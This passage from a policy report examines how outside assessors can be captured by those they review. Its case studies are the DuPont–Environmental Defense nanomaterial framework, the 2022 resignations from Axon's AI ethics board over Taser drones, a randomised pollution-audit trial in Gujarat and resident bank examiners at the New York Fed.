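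The partnership does not seem to have made Environmental Defense more timid towards government. When the EPA planned a voluntary programme for nanomaterials, the group's scientist Richard Denison testified that the agency's proposals had "actually set back the clock". He complained that officials had removed the regulatory backstop from the original plan and had "no plan B" (Environmental Defense's *EPA's Actions on Health Risks of Nanomaterials Called "Too Little, Too Late"*). This is evidence against the idea that the partnership had converted the group to self-regulation, but weaker evidence about whether the group had become less critical of DuPont, since Denison was criticising the EPA.

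### Whom did Environmental Defense represent?

George Kimbrell, a lawyer at one of the groups behind the letter, told Gale that DuPont and Environmental Defense "do not represent us." Environmental Defense had more than 500,000 members by 2008, but the unions and other groups in the coalition had never asked it to negotiate for them. The lack of representation was greatest on workplace safety. Factory workers are likely to be among the first people to inhale a new powder, and they had their own unions, but the joint group on workplace safety consisted of people from DuPont and Environmental Defense.

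Environmental Defense did not need a mandate to offer its scientists' judgement, but problems arise when others treat that judgement as the consent of environmentalists or the public. In an earlier article, *DuPont and Environmental Defense Fund Co-Constructing a Risk Framework for Nanoscale Materials* (2013), Krabbenborg notes that government agencies and chemical industry associations treat such organisations as "voices of civil society".

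Companies are selective about which critics they work with. DuPont's team said they would consider working with other groups, even Greenpeace, if they "leave the politics outside". Krabbenborg also cites research on how the chemical industry sorts campaign groups into good and bad. The industry considers groups good if they understand the science and warn their partners before running separate campaigns. If organisations pick their critics this way, the public will tend to hear from those who already came closest to agreeing with them.

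The coalition had no mandate to speak for the whole public either, only for the members of its unions and groups. But its letter could make the disagreement visible, so that no one who read it would think Environmental Defense had signed for the whole movement.

### Later use and regulation

The 2008 press release reported more than 3,000 downloads of the framework from nearly 100 countries. It also reported that General Electric had endorsed the framework, that the insurance market Lloyd's of London had encouraged insurers to look for evidence that projects followed it, and that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had said its own nanotechnology work had benefited from it. These are the partners' own claims, and most of them describe interest or praise. Besides DuPont, the only company the release names as having used the framework on its products is Nanostellar, a start-up.

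The framework's biggest success came in 2011, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on evaluating the risks of nanomaterials. Maynard compared the two documents in *International Standards Organization guidelines for evaluating nanomaterial risks* (2011), a post on his blog, 2020 Science. He found that ISO had openly based its report on the framework, tightening the prose but changing surprisingly little else. One company and one environmental group had negotiated the original text under a non-disclosure agreement, and it had now become international guidance. The coalition had feared much the same outcome when it wrote of the framework as a starting point for policy.

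Much less evidence supports its other fear, that the framework would delay binding rules. Governments were reluctant to regulate before the framework existed, and the EPA's voluntary programme grew out of a federal advisory committee's proposal that predated the draft. The framework may have made officials more comfortable with waiting, but nobody has shown that it did. It is just as hard to show that it led to any binding rule, although both partners kept asking for more federal attention to the risks. In December 2008 they signed a joint statement on federal safety research with several chemical companies and trade associations (Environmental Defense Fund's *National Research Council* (2008)). The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had signed the open letter 20 months earlier, also signed the statement.

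## Axon's AI ethics board and the 2022 resignations

In 2018 Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, set up a standing board of outsiders to advise it on new police technology, whereas DuPont's partnership with Environmental Defense had covered a single project. In 2022 most of the board's members resigned together after Axon announced a plan they had not reviewed.

Axon makes the Taser, which fires barbed probes carrying an electric current that makes a person's muscles contract. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), a report by the board members who resigned, reports that about 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers. Axon is also the country's largest producer of body-worn cameras and runs a platform where police store digital evidence. Artificial intelligence could greatly extend what these products do, for example by letting a camera compare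 the faces an officer passes with a list of wanted people.

### Who joined, and on what terms

Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and a founding member of the ethics board, said Axon knew it was working in a "fraught" area and wanted an independent body to guide it. He and others were a little sceptical but agreed to listen (The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*).

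Axon invited critics of police technology from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join the board, but most declined, some because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The board first met on 26 April 2018. That day, more than 40 groups sent it an open letter (Segarra, 2018, *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*). They wanted the board to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras, whatever the safeguards, and to put people from heavily policed communities at the centre of its work.

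The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers, people with police backgrounds and Mecole Jordan, a community organiser from Chicago. Jennifer Lynch, a litigator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), joined later. EFF, a digital rights group, had signed the open letter, but Lynch served in a personal capacity, as EFF (2022) disclosed.

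Axon picked the first members after consulting some of them. Those members then suggested others, whom the existing board ratified. Each member could take up to $15,000 a year ($5,000 plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings) and travel costs. Some refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that Friedman directs, towards staffing the board and preparing its report.

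The board existed to advise Axon, "not to formally approve particular products". In return, Axon made it several promises, which the board called its operating principles. The most important was to let the board discuss any new application with substantial ethical risks while Axon was still considering it, and before launch. The members wanted to be involved early because a company can change a design cheaply before building it.

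Axon also promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update. Under the non-disclosure agreements, members could speak freely about a technology once Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product, they had to keep what they knew about it confidential. The public might therefore never have found out if the board had succeeded in persuading Axon to abandon a product.

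### Face recognition, 2019

The board's first report, in June 2019, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour, and a false match could lead police to stop or arrest an innocent person. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing products that match faces to a database, but it supported software that only detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing footage.

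Axon agreed the same day. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", citing technological limitations and ethical concerns (Complex).

Axon probably gave up little by this decision. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. Still, the largest American maker of body cameras had publicly rejected a feature on ethical grounds, so competitors that offered it would have to explain why. The board took a milder position than the groups behind the open letter. It left open whether face recognition could ever be justified, and said it would return to the question if the technology became much more accurate and worked equally well for everyone.

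The resigning members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers (Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022)). They are describing their own achievements, but Axon had no obvious commercial reason to take either step.

### The armed drone and the vote

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person from farther away often use a gun. A Taser on a drone might let them stop the person without killing anyone or risking their own lives.

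The board spent more than a year on the proposal. It refused to consider drones for controlling protests or patrolling the border, and examined only the use it found most persuasive, which was as an alternative to firearms when approaching someone would endanger an officer. It then designed a pilot with the strictest safeguards it could think of. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Police would need permission from elected legislators and would have to publish video of each use. Axon could disable the weapon if an agency misused it.

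Members also wanted to know whether officers who carry Tasers use force more often, and Axon paid a social scientist to review the research. Only three studies gave much evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers and shootings did not fall, though incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Taser training first. In a Las Vegas study, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

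In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority accepted that the drone might save lives, but doubted the safeguards would survive outside the pilot. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. The majority also feared that competitors would follow Axon with armed drones that lacked its safeguards.

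This vote is good evidence that Axon had not captured the board. Smith regularly attended its meetings, Axon paid its members, and the first report repeatedly praises the company's staff. Under Kwak's theory, these conditions should have softened the members' criticism somewhat. Yet two-thirds of them voted against a project that Friedman described as one of Smith's dreams.

### The announcement about schools

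On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. This was less than three weeks after the vote, and the board had not yet explained its reasons to the company. The drones might sit in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them using cameras around the building. Smith told Reddit users that if the Taser failed, the operator could ram the drone into the attacker (Fortune (2022)).

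The board had briefly mentioned schools as a possible use but had never evaluated it. Axon told the members about the plan shortly before going public, and they objected strongly. "I begged Rick not to go public", Friedman later said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The members also had practical doubts. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and they close doors behind them. Axon proposed cutting openings in the doors. The plan also needed cameras throughout the school, and the board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance.

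In its announcement, as reprinted by UAS Vision, Axon mentioned the board's majority vote but said that the review concerned police use and took place before the shootings. This was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the vote had no bearing on schools. Most of the majority's objections were about how police behave in practice, and they would apply at least as strongly to a larger programme around children.

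Nine of the 12 members announced their resignation on 6 June. (Some press reports, including *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022), give the board 13 members.) The nine wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that Axon had now bypassed its commitment to consult them. Jordan, by then Mecole McBride, had voted for the police pilot, so for her at least, losing the vote cannot have been the reason for resigning.

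Axon announced the same day that it was pausing the project (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Smith said he had meant to start a conversation. He acknowledged that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings "led us to move quickly", and said the delivery date he had mentioned was not a launch timeline (Government Fleet). On a narrow reading, then, Axon had not broken its promise to consult the board before launching a product. But it had also promised to discuss risky applications while it was still considering them, and a few days' warning of a public announcement hardly counts as a discussion.

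### What an advisory board can do

An advisory board cannot stop a decision, but it can persuade the host, as it seems to have done over face recognition, or make a decision more damaging to the host by resigning in public. The host set up the board partly to gain legitimacy, and a joint resignation takes much of that away, because the outsiders who know the company's plans best have said publicly that they no longer trust it.

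The threat of resignation affects the host only if the host believes it. Suppose a mass resignation would cost a company three times what a project is worth to it. The company will still go ahead if it thinks the chance of a mass resignation is below one in three. Axon had rejected the board's advice before without a mass resignation, so Smith may have expected the members to put up with this decision too. A board can make its threat more believable by telling the host in advance what would make it leave. The fact that nine people left at once also matters, because a company can attribute a single departure to personal reasons.

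Once members have resigned, they can no longer use the threat of resignation to influence the company. They can still criticise it, but they no longer see its plans. The nine members who resigned published their full reasons in January 2023. Axon's own announcement made this easier, because their non-disclosure agreements still covered unreleased products and they could discuss only what the company had already revealed in public statements and patent filings.

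It's hard to tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the plan had also met a wave of public criticism. EFF thanked both the ethics board members and the people who had protested on social media. The resignations did give other critics an argument. A foundation that held Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the drone programme, citing the company's failure to seek meaningful input from its own ethics board.

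### After the board

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". When The Markup investigated a year later, an Axon executive vice president led the council, and The Markup found no public reports from it and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. Axon still describes the council as independent in press releases such as *Grande Prairie Police Service Becomes First Agency in Canada*.

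Smith returned to the armed drone within months, promoting the idea to teachers and school boards in January 2023, although Axon said it was a long way from being a product. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. Axon argued that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. In September 2023 a spokesman said that Axon was still exploring the concept and had nothing for sale.

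Axon's ordinary drone business has since grown. Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*, reports a $1.2 billion deal covering police in the United States and Canada, and mentions no armed drones. So the resignations seem to have delayed the Taser drone, and perhaps kept it out of schools, without ending Axon's interest in it.

Face recognition also returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). The system compared faces with a watch list of "high-risk offenders", and trained officers reviewed possible matches. According to the Daily Herald, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said it was not a product launch, but Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public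 debate, testing or expert vetting. The province's privacy commissioner warned that the police did not have approval for the trial, and the police replied that they didn't need it. The chair of the city's police commission expects a report before any further step, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

### Staying or leaving

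The Edmonton trial is the best argument that the members should have stayed. In 2019 the board had set conditions for reconsidering face recognition, but by 2025 it no longer existed and could not check whether Axon had met them. The members wrote in their resignation statement that the board had given them an unparalleled view of what police suppliers were thinking of making, which they could use to warn the public and legislators. They lost that view when they resigned, and the council that replaced them appears to have weaker terms. If Axon builds an armed drone, the people who spent a year designing safeguards for it will have no formal role in which to insist on them.

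But a seat on the board was valuable mainly because Axon had promised to consult it early, and the company had just ignored that promise on the project the board had studied for more than a year. Axon went on promoting the school plan in the media for several days after the members objected. If the members who resigned had stayed, their names would have lent credibility to a plan they considered useless against school shootings and harmful to pupils, and Axon would have learned that it could bypass them with few consequences. It is also far from certain that they could have prevented the Edmonton trial, since Axon had only ever ruled out face matching for the time being.

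On balance, the case for leaving looks stronger, mostly because the members had first tried to persuade the company in private. Friedman said outsiders had often attacked the members for working with Axon. After the board collapsed, some people in the civil liberties and racial justice community wrote to tell him it was good that the members had done the work and that they had stopped when they did.

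## Who pays the auditor: a randomised trial in Gujarat

Axon paid the members of its ethics board, and most still voted against a project its chief executive cared about. But they had other careers and did not depend on Axon's fees. A commercial auditor whose income comes from the companies it inspects has much more to lose by displeasing them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how this dependence affected pollution reports in Gujarat, India. They also tested a reform in a trial with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010.

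The plants in Gujarat brought in auditors because the law required it, and the auditors were not critics. The case therefore offers little evidence about co-optation, but unusually good evidence of what happens when an organisation chooses and pays its own assessor.

### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified private auditor each year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

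The scheme barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

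### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers used a lottery to decide which plants would move to a reformed system, and ended up with 233 plants there and 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
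2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

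Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements in both groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed emissions at plants in both groups.

### How often auditors reported false compliance

The pattern is clearest for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and put 73% of plants in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

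The auditors' readings bunched below the limit but the backcheck readings did not, so the bunching can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply. The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything.

The table compares the two systems. Its first three rows cover eight air and water pollutants together.

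| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Backchecks within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate backchecks just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. The standard error is 3.9 points, so the true reduction probably lies between about 16 and 31 points. Some plants never filed a report, and adjusting for differences between them and the rest lowers the estimate to 19 points.

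These figures also show how reliable a favourable report was. If the backchecks were right and auditors erred only in the plants' favour, about 44% of all readings under the old system were really over the limit, as were 34% of those that auditors reported as compliant. Under the reformed system, those shares were 38.5% and 8%. The old audits carried a little information, but a regulator who believed them would have missed about two-thirds of the violations.

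Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining that system. Capture in Gujarat seems to have been mostly material. Kwak's cultural capture would have been slower to disappear, because an auditor's outlook does not change from one plant to the next.

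### What the plants did

Pollution at the reformed plants averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread. The standard error was 0.10, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the highest readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations.

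Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, but with a standard error of 2.7, this was also indistinguishable from zero. The dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution, but mostly not by enough to meet the limits.

The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. When its inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits therefore worried only the plants with extreme pollution. In the first year, more than a quarter of the plants in each group also filed no audit report, although the official penalty was closure.

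The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought an estimated $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water, though the researchers call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reform group got the same package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers expected some parts to fail on their own. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can keep competing to be lenient. If a lottery assigns the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can bribe the assigned auditor. Higher pay without checks gives the auditor no added reason to report accurately.

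One clue is that reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others when pay for accuracy began, with a standard error of 0.09. This comparison is between years, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The other clue is that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise backcheck at one of their plants, presumably because they now expected more backchecks.

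The trial tested a package of changes, so it does not show that changing who pays the auditor would be enough. This matters for advice such as that in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to avoid direct financial dependence on audited companies. People who cite the trial sometimes credit payment alone. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI systems, summarises it as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors, which is true of the package as a whole.

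Governments face the same problem when they copy the reform. Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that required auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator also adopted a fee set in advance. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that provide for random selection (Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators as well. The Gujarat researchers' reasoning supports this, since randomly assigned auditors can still take bribes if nobody checks their work.

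### Changing the selection alone: Italy and South Korea

A reform in Italy offers better evidence on the effect of selection alone. Mayors there used to choose the accountants who audited their municipal budgets. In 2011 the national government replaced this with a random draw from a list, but did not change the rules on auditors' pay. Municipalities switched at different times, as their existing auditors' terms ran out, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared those that had switched with those still waiting.

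After the switch, municipalities' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They achieved this by collecting over 20% more property tax, without cutting spending. So changing who selects the auditor can make a difference even when the pay rules stay the same. The evidence is less direct than Gujarat's, though, because the study measured the health of the budgets and had no second set of readings to compare with the auditors' reports. Italy's national audit court also reviews what municipal auditors send it, so the auditors had some oversight.

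Cultural capture is a more plausible explanation for the Italian results. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards both figures were about 1% or less. The improvement came from places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, which suggests that social ties had been part of the problem. But mayors had also been able to reappoint auditors for a second term, and the improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had still been eligible for one, so social ties and the hope of reappointment probably both mattered.

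Auditors drawn at random may be less biased but also know less about the town. Vannutelli suggests this trade-off because the gains were larger when the auditors had more expertise. The reform was also politically fragile, and in 2019 large municipalities negotiated the return of their power to choose the head of the audit committee.

South Korea's results are more mixed. Since 2019, a company there may choose its financial auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim find that this system is associated with better financial reporting. But a study for the country's financial regulator found little effect from a set of reforms that included the system, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. Companies still pay the auditors the regulator picks, and have complained that they must accept very high fees because they can't go elsewhere.

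### Judgements that nobody can measure again

Gujarat's backchecks worked because the auditors had to answer a narrow question. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument a few days later and get its own reading. Vannutelli makes a similar point about the auditors she studied, who advise on a whole budget and have far more discretion than auditors who check a plant's compliance.

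A judgement about the safety of a complex system is even harder to check. A team taking measurements could not have settled the Gorleben dispute over cancer deaths from routine releases, because the plant did not exist and the predicted deaths were too few to detect among ordinary cancer deaths. Measurements also cannot settle how likely a rare accident or sabotage by an employee is.

It is hard to pay assessors for accuracy when there is no true value to compare their findings against. A host or regulator could reward them for agreeing with a second assessor, but this might punish the one who noticed what everyone else had missed. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, an experiment with Korean auditors, is somewhat encouraging. It used a hypothetical case about writing down an asset that had lost value, which is a matter of judgement. The results suggest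 that auditors accept less aggressive accounting and agree with each other more when the regulator picks them. But auditors who agree may still all be wrong, and those in the experiment faced no pressure from a real client.

Random assignment also needs enough assessors who are roughly interchangeable. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, but few people can assess a reprocessing plant, and they may need months to understand it. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor must put a lot of effort into learning about a client. Lower Saxony deliberately invited known critics, which a lottery would also rule out.

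Some of the Gujarat method would still apply. A safety report usually contains calculations and test results as well as judgements, and a second team can repeat a random sample of the calculations and tests without warning. An assessor who expects such checks has less reason to skip the work. For the judgements, readers would have to rely more on the other parts of the reform, which gave the host no say in who did the assessment or what they earned.

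## Resident bank examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York

In Gujarat, audits became more honest once plants could no longer choose their auditors or bargain over fees. American bank examiners already have similar protection. They are public officials whom the bank can't pick or dismiss, and by law it must give them the information they ask for. At the largest banks, some examiners also work on the premises all year. Anthropic has compared its own embedded evaluators to this arrangement. The examiners' experience shows how daily contact can affect assessors who don't need the host's money or permission.

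### Why examiners work inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, known as the New York Fed, is one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It supervises several of the country's largest banks. Its examiners judge a bank's finances, risk management and compliance with the law. A large bank can take on new risks within days, so an examiner who visits once a year will miss a lot. Regulators instead monitor banks continuously, using the reports that banks must file and the results of earlier examinations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*.

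On-site examiners can also learn how a bank makes money. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and a former investment banker, studied the New York Fed's examinations in 1997. He advised the New York Fed to spend more time understanding the banks and to replace the single year-end examination with continuous monitoring.

For years, the New York Fed staff stationed inside each bank were "relationship managers", who called in specialists for in-depth reviews. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* reports that in 2011 the New York Fed renamed them "business-line specialists" and placed experts in particular risks, such as credit or legal compliance, alongside them. The experts had their own supervisors but also answered to the Fed's senior official at the bank, who oversaw the business-line specialists too. Nobody had clearly settled who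 had the final say over a finding.

### Beim's review of the New York Fed

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to find out why its examiners had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Dudley gave him a team of eight senior officials and let him ask anyone anything, on the condition that the results stay secret. The team interviewed dozens of employees, and Beim later told senators that the report consists largely of their own words (Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015)). The report is therefore good evidence of how the staff saw their workplace, but it did not measure how often examiners softened a finding.

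The 27-page report describes a culture of deference to bosses and to banks. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Managers put findings through layers of review until everyone could agree, which usually weakened the findings. Risk specialists complained that relationship managers controlled access to "their" banks. Staff had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but according to Beim none of those meetings ended with a decision to act.

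One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused. He says they gave no argument for removing it and were simply embarrassed.

Beim recommended hiring "out-of-the-box thinkers", even at the risk of some "disruptive personalities", and judging staff partly on their willingness to contradict their managers. Dudley thanked him and never contacted him about the report again. In 2011 Congress's commission on the crisis released the report among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed it.

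Beim's review was itself an invited outside assessment, with far better access than most. He believes the promise of secrecy made his team more candid. But secrecy also meant that for two years no outsider could ask whether the New York Fed had done what he recommended.

### Segarra's finding on Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, seemed to be the kind of examiner Beim had in mind. The New York Fed hired her on 31 October 2011 and placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Her main task was to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Federal Reserve guidance called for such a policy to include a framework for assessing, monitoring and reporting conflicts.

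Segarra spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. In December a Goldman executive told the examiners that there was "no one policy per se". She received the separate divisions' policies in March, after two requests. Two divisions had no policy older than December 2011, so they had written theirs after her examination began. In April the executive responsible for managing conflicts said that Goldman had no definition of a conflict of interest. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy. She and another examiner both said that the compliance specialists stationed at other banks agreed.

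In May a business-line specialist pointed out that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts of interest. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, wrote to Segarra that the section seemed to define conflicts, prohibit them and tell employees what to do about them. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code fell short of the guidance.

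On 15 May Silva and his deputy tried to change Segarra's mind. Silva suggested saying that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. This would have been a milder criticism, and the suggestion resembles the bargaining over wording that Beim had described. Segarra refused, saying her superiors could overrule her after she had submitted her finding. Silva fired her eight days later and told her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to put her own judgement above everyone else's.

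The New York Fed says it dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and rejects the allegations about its supervision. Its complaint about her manner has some support. Colleagues had called her abrasive, and on her own recordings she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses. But one former colleague thought her direct questions needed asking, and called her "a breath of fresh air". In February her supervisor had told her that he was not questioning her knowledge or her assessments, but wanted her to be less "conclusory" and to say "definitely" only when others agreed. Beim had warned against making examiners wait for a consensus in this way.

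### The lawsuit and the recordings

Segarra sued in October 2013 under a law that protects employees of banking agencies who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation". The New York Fed asked the court to remove parts of her complaint from public view, because they contained confidential supervisory information. Such secrecy protects banks, since news of a problem could make customers withdraw their money, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge an examiner's work.

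In April 2014, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). It held that the law does not cover reports that a bank has ignored advisory guidance, and that refusing to change a finding is not in itself protected. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015). At this stage judges assume the plaintiff's facts are true and ask only whether the law offers a remedy, so neither court decided why the New York Fed had fired Segarra. An examiner who tests a bank against guidance may therefore have little protection under this law, even if her account is accurate.

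A document in the case disclosed that Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014. Soon afterwards, Goldman banned employees from trading individual stocks and bonds in certain situations, ProPublica reported.

Two months later Dudley told a Senate subcommittee that the senior supervisors had believed there was a policy. A Federal Reserve committee that oversees supervision of the largest banks had overruled Segarra, but Dudley did not say what evidence it had considered or whether that included hers (ThinkAdvisor's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra* (2014)).

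### Was it capture?

The recordings show plenty of deference, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that Goldman pushed for the softer finding. ProPublica's account contains no sign that Goldman asked for it. The objection came from another examiner, and Silva said the Federal Reserve's own lawyers had decided Goldman had a policy.

Silva also had a motive unrelated to pleasing Goldman. He told his team that he had been so frightened during the panic of September 2008 that he vomited, and that he never wanted to come close to that again. Segarra's complaint alleges that he feared Goldman would "explode" if its clients learned how badly it handled conflicts. A supervisor can reasonably worry about causing a bank run, but a bank would also welcome that worry in its regulator, and Kwak would probably expect the idea to spread easily among people who share an office building.

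Another episode fits cultural capture better. In January 2012 Goldman agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, which made Santander's finances look stronger, for a fee that Silva put at $40 million. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous about what the regulators thought. But after the team questioned the executives, one examiner worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. He suggested assuring Goldman that the questions were not necessarily a criticism. Beim attributes some of this behaviour to examiners' ordinary wish to stay on good terms with people they see every day.

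The length of an examiner's stay at a bank explains less than one might expect. Silva was new to supervision. Some of the restraint came from headquarters, where the general counsel had warned him not to claim powers over the Santander deal that the New York Fed lacked. The compliance specialists who agreed with Segarra also worked inside banks.

### What closeness buys and what it costs

Goldman told the examiners about the Santander deal late on a Friday, and it closed that Sunday, so working on site had given them little warning. But it did let them question the executives in person soon afterwards. The examiner who worried about future disclosures had a point. The law obliges a bank to answer questions, but examiners can ask only about things they have some reason to suspect, so a bank's willingness to volunteer information is useful to them.

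Segarra noticed that the deal's terms seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. According to Dudley, the New York Fed never approved the deal. It made Goldman tell Santander this and establish that Goldman had not claimed such approval for other transactions. A bank can thus try to use its examiners' presence as an endorsement, even when the examiners privately think a deal is shady.

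Examiners on site can also miss large problems. Senator Jeff Merkley asked Dudley why regulators with daily access had missed the secret accounts that Credit Suisse ran for American clients, which a Senate committee had uncovered. Dudley replied that supervisors focus on whether banks are financially sound and had never spent much effort on tax evasion.

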